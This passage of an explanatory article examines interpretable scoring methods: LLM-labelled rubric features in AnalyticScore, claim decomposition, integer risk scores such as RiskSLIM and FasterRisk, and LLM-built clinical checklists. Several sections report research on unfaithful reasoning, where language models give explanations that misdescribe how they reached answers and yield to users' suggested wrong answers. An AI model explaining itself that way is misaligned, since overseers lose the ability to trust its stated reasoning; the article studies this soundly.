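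AnalyticScore then turns each label into three yes/no features, "direct", "partial" and "absent", exactly one of which is 1. Fifteen statements therefore give 45 features. Separate features let the examiners' marks determine how much each label counts, so a partial paraphrase may count nearly as much as a direct one or not at all. If the system used the numbers 2, 1 and 0 directly, a partial paraphrase would always count half as much as a direct one.

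This labelling is expensive because each student's answer needs at least 45 runs, three for each of the fifteen statements. One exam question with 10,000 candidates would need at least 450,000. To reduce the cost, Kim and colleagues drew 10,000 random pairs of a student's answer and a statement. They had o4-mini, another OpenAI model, label the pairs and kept the outputs that agreed with the winning label. They then used these outputs to train Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model whose parameters Meta publishes, so an exam board can run it on its own computers. No person labelled any of the 10,000 pairs. The small model learned to imitate o4-mini, including its mistakes, and only a comparison with people can show whether it uses the labels as the instructions define them.

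### Seven people do the same task

For that comparison, Kim and colleagues took 50 pairs each from science, reading of informational texts and reading of literature. Five volunteers from a research university and two study authors labelled them, using the same definitions as the models. All seven had doctoral-level training and teaching experience, and none had seen the models' labels.

The work took each of them between two and a half and three and a half hours, or 60 to 84 seconds a pair. At that pace, checking one student's answer against 15 statements would take 15 to 21 minutes, although staying with the same answer would save some rereading. A teacher could do this for a disputed mark but hardly for a whole year group.

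The table gives the main results, rounded. Krippendorff's alpha measures how well the seven people agreed, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) compares a model's labels with the label that most of the people chose. It also corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1, and it penalises confusing 2 with 0 four times as heavily as confusing neighbouring labels.

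| Subject area | Agreement among people (alpha) | Small model and human majority (QWK) | o4-mini and human majority (QWK) | Small model on "partial" (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.21 |
| Informational texts | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| Literature | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.18 |

Kim and colleagues call the agreement among people good. That is generous, because Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the alpha measure, advises researchers to draw firm conclusions only from values above 0.8 and tentative ones from values above about 0.67. The readers were also highly educated, and two of them had helped to design the task. The small model's figure in the science row comes from a comparison with the majority, in which individual slips cancel out, whereas alpha compares individuals with each other, so the row doesn't show that the model labels better than a person.

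The last column shows that the small model rarely agreed with people about which pairs were partial, which can't be seen from the overall figures. F1 for a label is twice the number of pairs to which both the model and the people gave that label, divided by the number to which the model gave it plus the number to which the people did. The small model's F1 for "partial" was roughly 0.2, the score it would get if it and the people each called ten pairs partial but agreed on only two. For "direct" its F1 was 0.89 in science, 0.61 in informational texts and 0.87 in literature. For "absent" it was above 0.9 in all three, but its 0.92 in literature is no better than a labeller would have scored by calling every pair absent, because people found the statement absent from about 86 per cent of pairs there.

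The score for "Partial" is low partly because the label is rare. The researchers estimate that people would give it to 4 per cent of all pairs in science and 5 per cent in literature, so a few disagreements lower the score sharply. But the small model did little better on informational texts, where the estimate is 18 per cent, so the definition also seems to be at fault. A reader has to decide what the "main parts" of a statement are, yet the first prompt called for statements too simple to have parts, such as "Pythons are generalists".

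Examiners call this problem partial credit. In *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, Sapkota and Murshed (2026) had six language model configurations mark 28 students' discrete mathematics exams, first with strict instructions and then with instructions to reward valid ideas despite imperfect presentation. The generous instructions brought every model's marks closer to the human ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average error in the exam total fell from 12.7 points to 8.0. But the correlation between its totals and the human totals fell from 0.58 to 0.34, so it became worse at telling stronger students from weaker ones. Sapkota and Murshed added the generous version after seeing that the strict one was too harsh, which makes the improvement less surprising. The exams and models were the same in both conditions, so the differences came from the instructions on partly correct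 work.

### What fifty pairs can show

The sample is too small to rank the models or the subjects. Kim and colleagues used labels from a third model, GPT-4.1-mini, to choose the 50 pairs so that each label was about equally common, then weighted the results to match the true frequencies. In literature, GPT-4.1-mini had labelled about 87 per cent of all pairs "absent". About 17 sampled pairs represent these, so each carries about 5 per cent of the total weight, while a pair it had labelled "direct" carries less than 0.2 per cent.

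If most people found a direct paraphrase in one of those 17 pairs and o4-mini found nothing, that one disagreement would lower o4-mini's kappa by about 0.3. In the literature row, o4-mini scores 0.31 lower than the small model that learned from it. Such a large gap in the small model's favor would be odd, but a single pair could explain it.

The published 95 per cent intervals are nevertheless only about 0.01 or 0.02 wide. The researchers calculated them by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new samples from the original one, here with heavily weighted pairs more likely to be drawn. In a new sample of 50, a pair with 5 per cent of the weight would appear two or three times on average, but sometimes not at all and sometimes five times or more. If one such pair can move the result by 0.3, the intervals should be far wider. The study does show that trained people can label with fair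 agreement, and that the small model usually recognises a direct paraphrase in science. It is still unknown whether the small model reads literature better than o4-mini.

Larger studies of similar tasks are fairly encouraging. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) used 631 German answers in economics and medicine that two to five people had rated on a total of 103 criteria. When a language model replaced one of the human raters, the group still agreed as well as before on 91 of the criteria. This result is for the best of 523 combinations of model and prompt, so an exam board that has to choose one in advance may do worse. Baumartz and colleagues also cite Deng and colleagues, who found that models agree less with human raters as criteria change from yes/no questions to finer scales. AnalyticScore's trouble with its middle label fits that pattern.

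### A checkable label from an opaque model

Nobody can follow how Llama-3.1-8B's eight billion parameters turn a student's answer into a label, so this step is a black box however well its labels match people's. AnalyticScore replaces one opaque judgement, the mark, with 15 smaller opaque judgements and a sum. Kim and colleagues accept this because their principles require only that a person be able to do each step and replace its result.

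Even a black box can meet the requirement that a person be able to carry out each step. If a neural network reads an answer and gives it a mark from 0 to 3, a teacher can do the same, and the school can record her mark instead. The network is then interchangeable with a person, although it explains nothing. Someone could even add a second step, copying the mark into a register, and call the result a chain. The Stanford principles rely on two other requirements, grounded features and well-defined steps, to exclude such cases. But steps can be more or less well defined, so whether a model is excluded depends largely on how small its steps are and how firmly the instructions tie each result to the evidence.

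Small steps make a disputed mark easier to check. Suppose a parent disputes a mark of 1. If it came from the neural network, the teacher has to mark the whole answer again, and if she gives it a 2, nobody can tell whether the network made a mistake or she is more generous. With AnalyticScore, the parent can point to a sentence about pythons and ask why "Pythons are generalists" is labelled 0. The teacher then only has to decide whether the sentence paraphrases that statement. If it does, the label is wrong according to its written definition, regardless of how the language model arrived at it.

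A 0 is harder to confirm than to refute, because the teacher has to read the whole answer to be sure that a statement is missing. This is quick with the answers in this collection, which average between 24 and 59 tokens (words or pieces of words) depending on the question. Confirming that nobody recorded a particular symptom in a patient's 200-page file would be a large task.

Checking labels one by one can also miss a bias in favour of fluent writers. The model processes the whole answer every time it labels a statement, so fluent prose might change a doubtful "absent" to "partial". Human examiners have a similar weakness, called the halo effect. If the definition allows either label, nobody can prove the chosen one wrong, and the bias can affect all 15 steps without any of them containing a clear mistake. Vague labels are therefore a more serious fault than their rarity suggests. Detecting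 the bias would take a different kind of check, such as giving the model the same content in elegant and in clumsy prose and comparing the labels.

Readable features are of little use for correcting a mark that doesn't depend on them. In *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026), a neural network marks each piece of writing, and software separately describes the writing by 61 features, including measures of vocabulary, sentence structure and cohesion. The network doesn't use these features, so a teacher who corrects an error in one of them won't change the mark.

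### How large a step should be

Kim and colleagues ask for atomic statements, but "atomic" has no settled definition. *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) calls the matter contentious and proposes that an atomic claim should be impossible to split without losing meaning, be detailed enough to avoid ambiguity, be worth verifying and make sense on its own. These aims can conflict. "Both animals eat one plant" is short, but a reader needs to know which animals and which plant. Naming them makes the statement clear but turns it into two claims.

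Some researchers use a stopping rule instead of a definition. In *VeriTrail* (2025), a system for finding unsupported claims in machine-written text, a language model splits a claim into parts and then tries to split each part again. It stops when a split returns only one part, or after 20 attempts. The rule always gives a result, but a different model might stop at different parts.

Splitting a claim too little or too much can cause errors. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) analyzed wrong verdicts and found that when a claim with several parts was left whole, the checking model tended to accept it on evidence for only some of them. In *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025) broke statements such as "The String is a collection of poetry" into pieces as small as "String exists", which are easy to confirm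 but tell a reader almost nothing.

Lu and colleagues also measured which size suits a checker best. They define a claim's atomicity as

atomicity = log₂(number of facts in the claim)

so one fact gives 0, two give 1 and four give 2. They then recorded how confident several small language models were in their verdicts on claims of each size. A version of Llama with eight billion parameters, which could look up relevant passages, was most confident about single facts. A smaller model that researchers had trained specifically for fact-checking was most confident about claims containing four. Confidence rose and fell with accuracy in most of these tests. It was not a perfect guide, however, and on one of the two collections of claims, a splitting method that Lu and colleagues had trained to raise confidence did so without making the verdicts much more accurate.

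The best size of a step therefore depends on who carries it out. AnalyticScore needs a size that suits both a language model and a teacher, but the best size for each may differ. The seven annotators worked with only one kind of statement, so their work doesn't show whether it does.

Using smaller steps also means using more of them, and each can go wrong. If every label is right 95 per cent of the time and the mistakes are independent, all 15 labels will be right for only 46 per cent of answers (0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46). A wrong label does not always change the mark, since the total may stay on the same side of the threshold, but someone who checks the labels will often find one to object to.

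Perhaps the most practical way to test a step is to have several people follow the written instructions separately and compare their results. If the results differ, the instructions still leave a decision open, and the designers should split or reword the step. By this test, AnalyticScore's labelling needs more work. One possible fix is to drop the "partial" label and split any statement that seems to need it into two, each with its own yes/no question. Readers would still disagree about borderline cases, but a teacher could see which half of the statement they disagreed about.

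### Answering the parts separately

AnalyticScore's sub-questions are the same for every student. Researchers have also let language models break up questions themselves, hoping that the written reasoning would more faithfully reflect how the models reached their answers. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, call their most thorough version factored decomposition. Asked whether the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore, the model first writes a sub-question about each band. It answers each one in a separate conversation containing only that sub-question, and gets 1996 and 2004. It can revise its list and ask more. Finally, it receives the original question again with all the sub-questions and their answers, and chooses an answer.

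The separate conversations are meant to keep out irrelevant influences. If a user adds that the answer is probably "no", the conversation about when The Shins formed does not include that remark. Radhakrishnan and colleagues compared the method with ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning and with a version in which the model writes and answers its sub-questions in one continuous text. They tested one model, related to Claude 1.3, on 1,200 multiple-choice questions.

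| | Chain of thought | Sub-questions in one text | Sub-questions answered separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after researchers planted a mistake in the reasoning | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer (percentage points) | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

Both kinds of decomposition made the answers depend more on the written reasoning, but only answering the sub-questions separately reduced the influence of the user's suggestion. Answering them in one continuous text increased that influence, so the isolation seems to have helped more than the question-and-answer format. Separate answering did not help against every bias, since the three methods did about equally well when the right answer in the worked examples was always A. It also lowered accuracy by four points, perhaps partly because the model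 sometimes wrote sub-questions that made no sense without their context.

More recent tests have been less favourable. In *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) tried their own version of factored decomposition on three newer open models. Their 100 questions described two people who differed in details such as age or disability, and asked something that the description did not settle. The researchers changed one detail at a time to measure its effect on the answers, then correlated these effects with how often the model mentioned each detail as a reason. Decomposition raised the correlation from 0.62 to 0.72 for Gemma-4-12B and by less than 0.05 for two versions of Qwen3.5, all well within the margin of error. In the larger Qwen model, it did not reduce the number of details that influenced the answer without appearing in the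 explanation.

Luo and colleagues point out that the model still has the full question when it generates its sub-questions, so a bias can affect which ones it generates. They had more success in that model with a cruder method. They deleted every detail of the question that the model's explanation had not credited and then asked again, which cut the number of hidden influences from 12 to 6. AnalyticScore avoids biased sub-questions because its statements are fixed before it marks a new student's answer. It also combines its results with a sum, whereas the model in factored decomposition can ignore its sub-answers when it makes its final choice. But AnalyticScore's labeller still reads the entire answer and could be influenced by parts unrelated to the statement.

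Even if a question divides sensibly into steps, a model may not follow those steps when it answers the whole question at once. In *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026), researchers gave Gemma-3-27B questions that seem to require two steps, and also asked about each step separately. The model sometimes got the whole question right and the first step wrong, at rates of 25 per cent for Arabic and 33 per cent for Chinese. Similarly, the school method that Claude 3.5 Haiku gave for adding 36 and 59 misdescribed how it had found the sum.

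Forcing a model to work in steps can make it less accurate, even when the steps are right. In *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prepared sub-questions for 1,433 factual questions and checked every set by hand. For example, to find the founding member of the European Union with the northernmost capital, a model had to list the founding members, name their capitals and choose the northernmost. Answering the sub-questions in separate conversations raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-72B, a mid-sized model, from 32 to 61 per cent on one of six sets of questions. The far more capable GPT-5.1 did worse with separate conversations on five of the six sets and lost almost eight percentage points on one. These questions test what a model remembers, while AnalyticScore's labeller is given the student's answer, so the losses may not carry over to marking.

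The stepwise answers were useful even with the stronger models, because when they differed from the direct answers, it was a good sign that the direct answers were wrong. An exam board could try something similar by running an opaque grader alongside AnalyticScore and sending a teacher any student answers they score differently. The teacher could then check AnalyticScore's 15 labels, perhaps starting with any marked "partial".

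## Adding up points and comparing the total with a threshold

Once every statement has a label, AnalyticScore has no more use for the language model, and it gets from the labels to a mark by addition. Kim and colleagues fitted a separate weight for each pairing of a statement with a label. Any one answer uses 15 of these weights, one for each statement, and Kim and colleagues call their sum its evidence value:

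η = w₁(ℓ₁) + w₂(ℓ₂) + … + w₁₅(ℓ₁₅)

Here ℓ₁ is the answer's label for the first statement, and w₁(ℓ₁) is the weight that goes with that label. Thresholds divide the possible sums into bands, one for each mark, and the answer gets mark j if

θⱼ ≤ η < θⱼ₊₁

The lowest band has no lower limit and the highest has no upper one.

### A mark worked out by hand

The table shows a shortened version of the question about pandas, koalas and pythons, with four statements and invented weights. In this example, a sum below 0.6 earns no marks, a sum of at least 0.6 but below 1.8 earns one, and a sum of 1.8 or more earns two.

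| Statement | Weight if direct (2) | Weight if partial (1) | Weight if absent (0) | This student's label | Added to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas and koalas each eat mainly one plant | 1.2 | 0.7 | −0.3 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Pythons are generalists | 1.0 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Pythons eat many kinds of prey | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Pandas and koalas are both bears | −0.6 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
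| Total | | | | | 1.5 |

The student gets one mark. Suppose a teacher finds the words "Pythons are the generalists" in the answer and changes the second label from 0 to 2. The sum rises from 1.5 to 2.7, and the student gets two marks. A colleague who thought the wording was only a partial paraphrase would get a sum of 2.0, which also earns two marks, so their disagreement doesn't change this student's mark. The last statement is a mistake (koalas are marsupials) and lowers the sum of any student who makes it. If the labeller had missed it here, correcting that label would lower the original sum only to 0.8, and the student would still get one mark.

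AnalyticScore's explanations include an "if instead" line, which gives the mark that a different label would produce. Each of the 15 statements has two other possible labels, so there are 30 possible single changes, and a person can work out the result of any one with one subtraction and one addition.

The weights and thresholds come from answers that human examiners have already marked. Kim and colleagues used a form of ordinal logistic regression, a method for outcomes that come in order. If the examiners gave an answer mark j, the fitting procedure charges it a penalty of

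log(1 + exp(θⱼ − η)) + log(1 + exp(η − θⱼ₊₁))

and looks for the weights and thresholds that make the total penalty small. The first term grows as the sum falls towards the lower edge of the correct band and beyond it, and the second does the same at the upper edge. For an answer that deserved one mark in the example, the penalty is 0.88 in the middle of the band, at 1.2, and 1.02 at 2.0, where the answer would wrongly get two.

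A single weight means little by itself. If someone added 1 to all three weights for "Pythons are generalists" and 1 to both thresholds, no student's mark would change. Changing a statement's label changes a student's mark only if the difference between the two labels' weights, such as the 1.2 between "absent" and "direct", is enough to move the student's total across a threshold. The scoring rule also doesn't require a direct paraphrase to earn more than a partial one. The examiners' marks should usually produce that order, but "partial" is rare and the small model labels it badly, so there is little good evidence for its weights. Before students see the weights, a test designer should check for statements whose weights are in an odd order.

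Adding up points also works poorly when credit for one part of an answer depends on another part. In the question about a character trait and its evidence, an examiner might accept the evidence only if the student has named the trait it supports, but a sum counts the evidence either way. Kim and colleagues concede that their scoring rule may not capture such logic in complex questions. Designers could add a feature for "trait and matching evidence together", but this would add one more thing to check.

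Dividing a single total into bands makes sense only if the possible outcomes have an order, as marks do. For unordered outcomes, Grzeszczyk, Trzciński and Sitek (2024), in *MISS*, give each feature a separate number of points for each outcome. In their example, which identifies three species of iris, each flower gets three totals, and the model predicts the species with the highest. A person can still work this out by simple addition, but has to calculate three totals instead of one.

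### Why rounding can fail

AnalyticScore can use weights like 0.37 because a computer does the sum. A nurse who works from a printed card needs small whole numbers. Designers have often obtained these by fitting an ordinary logistic regression, which adds the weights of the features present to a constant and converts the sum s into a probability,

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−s))

and then rounding each weight. Suppose the weights of four features are 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.4. Rounded to the nearest whole number, they become 0, 0, 0 and 1, so three of the features vanish. Before rounding, a patient with those three features had 1.2, almost as much as the 1.4 of a patient with only the fourth. Afterwards she has nothing, like a patient with no risk factors at all.

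Multiplying the weights before rounding helps. Doubling them gives 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 2.8, which round to 1, 1, 1 and 3. Multiplying them by five gives exactly 2, 2, 2 and 7, but the sums are harder to do in one's head. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *FasterRisk*, point out that there are infinitely many multipliers and that the best one isn't obvious. They also describe a source of error that arises before rounding. To get a model with few features, statisticians often penalise the total size of the weights, which pushes many to zero but also shrinks the rest. In their example, a regression of this kind gives weights of 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15. Rounding turns these into 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the strongest feature counts no more than the third.

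The multiplier need not trouble the person who uses the card. If m is the multiplier, the designer divides the total by m when preparing the table that converts totals into risks:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(total + constant) / m))

The user adds whole numbers and looks up the result. To get these whole numbers, Liu and colleagues try about twenty multipliers, and for each they round the weights one at a time instead of all at once. After rounding one weight down, the procedure can round a related weight up to compensate, if that fits the data better.

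In *How Simple Can It Get?*, Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026) use a cruder safeguard for credit scores. They scale the weights so that the strongest feature gets, say, five points, round the rest, and then give every remaining feature at least one point. Weights of 1.4, 0.9 and 0.4 for high credit use, a short time in employment and low age become 5, 3 and 1. An applicant who meets the first two conditions has eight points, above the example's threshold of six. The one-point minimum keeps weak features on the card but can exaggerate their effect. A feature with a twentieth of the top weight scales to a quarter of a point but gets one.

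Lumadjeng and colleagues also compared their simplified rules with the original equation. The rules could still predict defaults well while agreeing less and less with the equation about which applicants were riskier. A rounded score can therefore be a useful model but a poor description of the model it came from. Anyone who uses the score to decide cases should test the score itself, since it may not be as accurate as the unrounded equation.

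### Choosing features and points together

Rounding goes wrong because it treats whole numbers as an afterthought. In *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, Ustun and Rudin (2016) make them a condition from the start. Their method, RiskSLIM, looks for the points that minimise

(1/n) Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢsᵢ)) + C × (number of features used)

where every number of points must be a small integer, for instance from −5 to 5. The sum runs over the n patients in the data. For patient i, sᵢ is the total, including a constant, and yᵢ is 1 if the patient had the outcome and −1 if not.

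The first part of the formula, the logistic loss, is the average penalty for poor probabilities. For a patient who has a heart attack, the penalty is 0.11 if the score put the chance at 90 per cent, 0.69 at 50 per cent and 2.30 at 10 per cent. Because confident mistakes raise the average so much, the method favours scores whose predicted risks match what happens. The second part adds C for each feature used, so RiskSLIM includes a feature only if doing so lowers the average penalty by more than C. A higher C therefore gives a shorter card.

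There are too many possible cards to try them all. Ten features with eleven possible point values each allow about 26 billion combinations. RiskSLIM narrows the search by using the shape of the logistic loss, which is like a bowl. A flat surface that touches the bowl at one point, called a cutting plane, lies below it everywhere else. Several cutting planes together approximate the bowl from below, and a computer can search this approximation far more quickly than the bowl itself because it no longer has to go through every patient's record.

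Earlier methods of this kind solved the whole approximate problem, added another plane at the solution and started again. When the points must be whole numbers, each round takes much longer than the last and the search stalls. Ustun and Rudin instead divide the possible cards into regions, such as those that give age at most two points and those that give it three or more. In each region, the solver ignores the whole-number condition and finds the lowest penalty the planes allow. If that penalty is worse than that of the best card found so far, the solver discards the region, because no card in it can do better. Otherwise it divides the region further, adding a new plane whenever it finds a whole-number solution.

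At any moment the solver has the value of the best card found so far and a lower limit that no card can beat. Grzeszczyk and colleagues, whose method adapts this search, define the optimality gap as

ε = 1 − (lower limit) / (best value found)

If the best card found so far scores 0.40 and the lower limit is 0.38, the gap is 5 per cent. A gap of zero proves that no better card exists for those data, features and limits on the points. If a score with a gap of zero performs badly, the hospital knows that it must relax its own conditions, perhaps by allowing a sixth feature. If it had rounded a regression instead, it couldn't tell whether the rounding or the short list of features was to blame. The proof covers only the patients in the data, though, so the score may still do worse on new ones.

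As RiskSLIM searches for an exact solution, the number of regions left to search can grow exponentially with the number of features, as Liu and colleagues note. RiskSLIM also has no multiplier, so one point always multiplies the odds by about 2.7. A feature whose ideal weight is 0.4 must get zero or one point, though the method can adjust the other points and the constant to compensate. FasterRisk does not prove optimality, but it allows multipliers and runs in minutes. It builds models one feature at a time, keeps the ten most promising at each stage, and ends with a collection of cards that are almost equally good.

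Two of those cards predict whether a breast lesion is malignant in patients who are having a biopsy. Both subtract five points for a clearly bounded lesion and add four for an irregular shape, two for a spiky margin and three for an age of 60 or over. The first also subtracts two for an oval shape, while the second adds one for an age of 45 or over. Their areas under the curve on unseen patients are 0.853 and 0.859. For a woman of 50 with an oval, clearly bounded lesion, the first gives −7 points and a risk of 6.0 per cent, and the second gives −4 points and a risk of 9.7 per cent. She can follow every step of either sum without learning that the other card exists.

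### Scores inside a score

Credit files contain too many features for a short card. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) divides 23 features of about 10,000 applicants for home-equity loans into ten groups, which it calls subscales. One of them, "Trade Open Time", covers the length of the applicant's credit history. Each subscale is a small scoring system that estimates the chance of default from its own features alone. A second layer multiplies the ten probabilities by weights, adds them up and converts the sum into a final probability:

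rₖ = σ(bₖ + points in subscale k)

p = σ(b + c₁r₁ + c₂r₂ + … + c₁₀r₁₀)

Here σ converts a sum to a probability in the same way as in logistic regression, and the b terms are constants. A loan officer can find the subscale that contributed most to a refusal and then examine the features in it, which is easier than reading 23 features at once.

The design also prevents a longer credit history from raising the risk score, a result that would be hard to defend to a customer. Lenders expect the estimated risk to fall as a history gets longer, but in data from a few thousand people it won't fall smoothly. The model therefore uses overlapping conditions and doesn't allow them negative points, so a longer history can never raise the score, whatever the fitted values are. In an invented example, a history of under 48 months adds 0.3 points and a history of under 24 months adds another 0.5. Someone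 with 12 months gets 0.8, someone with 36 gets 0.3 and someone with 60 gets nothing.

However, the second layer makes individual features harder to follow. A change in one feature passes through two curved conversions, and its effect on the final probability depends on the rest of the file. The extra layer also seems to have reduced accuracy somewhat. *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues) compared eight models on public credit and bankruptcy data. The one-layer version had an average rank of 2.5, where 1 is best, and the two-layer version had 5.3. A lender would choose the two-layer version because someone can question each of its ten intermediate results separately.

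### Checklists from a language model

All these methods select from features that someone has already defined. In *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents*, Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar (2026) have a language model propose the features. Their system, AgentScore, produces checklists in which every item is worth one point, as in the Marburg score. They argue that adding 5 and subtracting 3 is an unnecessary burden on a doctor under pressure.

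GPT-5 receives a description of the data and summary statistics, but no individual patient records. It proposes items in a fixed format that allows thresholds, ratios of two measurements, changes over time and short combinations with "and" or "or". Ordinary software then tests each item on the data. It rejects items that barely separate patients with the outcome from those without, or that pick out nearly the same patients as an item already on the list. A second language model removes items that make no medical sense, and a third assembles a short checklist and revises it as the software measures how well each version predicts the outcome. The software also sets the threshold for the total, maximizing the sum of the share of patients with the outcome that the checklist flags and the share of patients without it that the checklist does not flag.

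On eight prediction tasks from American hospital records, AgentScore's checklists had an average area under the curve of 0.71, compared with 0.68 for FasterRisk, 0.66 for RiskSLIM and 0.62 for an older method that also gives every item one point. However, AgentScore beat all the other point-based methods in that comparison on only three of the eight tasks. It could also create features that the other methods weren't given, so the gain may come from better items more than from a better way of choosing among them. AgentScore also did well against scores already in use. For example, a checklist built from data on British cystic fibrosis patients separated high-risk from low-risk patients in Canada better than two common criteria for lung transplants.

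The language model's medical knowledge helped little without the checks. When Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues let the model write checklists freely, the average fell to 0.59. Removing only the rounds of revision, or only the test for overlapping items, lowered the average to 0.69.

The cystic fibrosis checklist shows how much a reader can learn from a finished rule without knowing how its author arrived at it. Two points or more mean high risk, and each of these items is worth one:

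- lung function has fallen by at least 15 per cent from its best level in five years;
- lung function is at or below 50 per cent of the predicted value;
- lung function is at or below 30 per cent of the predicted value;
- the patient has had intravenous antibiotics for at least 15 days in hospital or 20 at home.

Anyone with lung function at 30 per cent or below meets both the second and third items, which is enough to be classed as high risk whatever the other answers are. Very poor lung function therefore counts twice, even though the items have equal weights. That may be medically sound, and a doctor can notice it in a minute and decide. However, the list doesn't specify the period that "high risk" covers, and the paper describes the outcome as death within one year in one place and within three years in another. A doctor could therefore carry out every step correctly and still tell a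 patient the wrong period.

Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues also asked 18 clinicians from six countries to compare four of the checklists with FasterRisk scores for the same tasks, and to assume that both were equally accurate. In 71 per cent of the 72 comparisons, the clinicians thought the checklist easier to apply at the bedside, and in 81 per cent they would rather have put it into use. The significance tests overstate the strength of this evidence because they treat the 72 judgements as independent, although each clinician made four of them. The clinicians gave their opinions without scoring any patients.

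### Rules written as a program

In *Medical Heuristic Learning*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) give the language model more freedom. The model writes a short program that predicts an outcome, either by adding points and comparing the total with a threshold or by following a branching series of questions. Before it starts, software summarises how each feature relates to the outcome in the training data, and the model lists background knowledge about each feature and suggests thresholds. After each version, the model receives examples of patients the program got wrong, including patients the previous version got right, and makes a small change. At the end, the software keeps the version that did best on a separate set of patients. The program then runs without the language model.

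In one run on critical care records, the first version correctly flagged about 95 per cent of the patients with the outcome but correctly ruled out only about 15 per cent of those without it. Changes to the thresholds and points in later versions improved this balance, and the software selected version nine. Every version is available as readable code, so when a hospital starts recording a new measurement, its staff can see which lines changed as a result.

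Xu and colleagues report F1 for patients with the outcome, and stress that their method did well with very little data. Trained on ten people, it reached 0.623 at predicting depression from blood measurements, while CORELS, a method that learns lists of rules, reached 0.411. But half of the people in the test set had depression, so calling everyone depressed would give an F1 of 0.667. Even with a thousand training cases and GPT-5.5 writing the programs, the average F1 was 0.664. Those programs identified 90 per cent of the people with depression but only 19 per cent of those without it, so they were right about 55 per cent of the time. The results on critical care were better, with an F1 of up to 0.731.

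The method was also more robust than the others when nearly all the training cases had the same outcome. On the critical care data, when one outcome was fifty times as common as the other, only this method still recognised a reasonable share of both groups. But the other methods were at a disadvantage, because Xu and colleagues didn't apply the standard remedies of reweighting the rare cases or moving the cut-off from 50 per cent. In their own method, they used instructions to discourage the language model from giving nearly everyone the same prediction.

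Nobody can trace how GPT-5 or any other language model came up with a rule. This matters less for AgentScore and these programs, which use the language model only to create the rule, than for AnalyticScore, where an opaque model labels every new answer. A doctor applying the finished rule can see every step.

Reading the rule won't reveal a useful feature that the language model never proposed. Different language models also write different rules from the same data. For example, programs by Gemini 3.1 Pro were more balanced than those by GPT-5.5. Xu and colleagues require the language model to add a comment to each branch of the program giving the reason for it. These comments don't affect the calculation, and the automatic checks don't establish that they are medically correct. A reviewer should judge the conditions and the points, and treat the comments like any other explanation a language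 model writes about its own work.

### What a point means

People can add points easily and still misunderstand them, because the conversion from a sum to a probability is nonlinear. Dervovic and colleagues describe two loan customers, Alice with a risk of 10 per cent and Bob with 25 per cent. Both learn that a certain change would add 1.61 to their sums, which multiplies the odds by five. Alice's odds go from 1:9 to 5:9, and her risk rises to about 36 per cent. Bob's odds go from 1:3 to 5:3, and his risk rises to about 63 per cent. If the lender refuses anyone with a risk of 50 per cent or more, the change would lead it to refuse Bob but not Alice.

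To test whether people can read such weights, Dervovic and colleagues sent a questionnaire to AI researchers and practitioners at their own firm, JP Morgan, and analysed 36 people's answers. Each scenario gave the weights of a model with two features, one input with its output, and a change to one of the features. Participants had to say whether the output would rise or fall, and by roughly how much. Some models were logistic, and the others were straight-line approximations of them, in which a weight adds the same amount to everyone's probability until that probability reaches 0 or 1.

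Most participants could tell the direction of the change with both the logistic and the straight-line models. When they were asked for its size, the most common answer with the logistic models was "don't know", and wrong answers came second. With the straight-line models, most answers were right, and success rates were 23 to 50 percentage points higher. The participants didn't know what kind of model they were looking at, so they couldn't have applied the logistic formula even if they knew it. The study shows that weights alone are a poor explanation of a probability, but it doesn't show that experts fail when they have the whole calculation.

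The straight-line version divides every weight by about 5.2. Alice and Bob would then each gain 31 percentage points, giving them risks of 41 and 56 per cent. This version hardly changed how well the models ranked people, but it turns any risk below about 7 per cent into zero and any above about 93 per cent into 100 per cent, which would be unacceptable for a disease that kills one patient in fifty.

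A printed table of risks avoids much of the problem, since the user doesn't have to do the conversion. CHADS₂, which doctors use to estimate the risk of stroke in people with an irregular heartbeat, gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or over, and two for an earlier stroke. The table that Ustun and Rudin reproduce puts the risk at 1.9 per cent for no points, 2.8 for one, 12.5 for five and 18.2 for six. But a doctor can still misjudge how much a single point adds. High blood pressure raises the risk by 0.9 percentage points for a patient with no other points, and by 5.7 for a patient who already has five. AnalyticScore doesn't have this difficulty when it gives a mark, because the total determines the band directly and nobody needs a probability.

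The other misreading, which no table can correct, is to take the sign of a weight as a fact about the world. Lipton's example is flu vaccination, and some invented figures show how its weight can change sign depending on the other features in the model. Of 1,000 old people, 800 have had the vaccine, and of 1,000 young people, 200 have. Flu puts 20 per cent of unvaccinated old people in hospital and 10 per cent of vaccinated ones. The rates for the young are 2 and 1 per cent.

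| | Vaccinated | Not vaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Old people in hospital | 80 of 800 | 40 of 200 |
| Young people in hospital | 2 of 200 | 16 of 800 |
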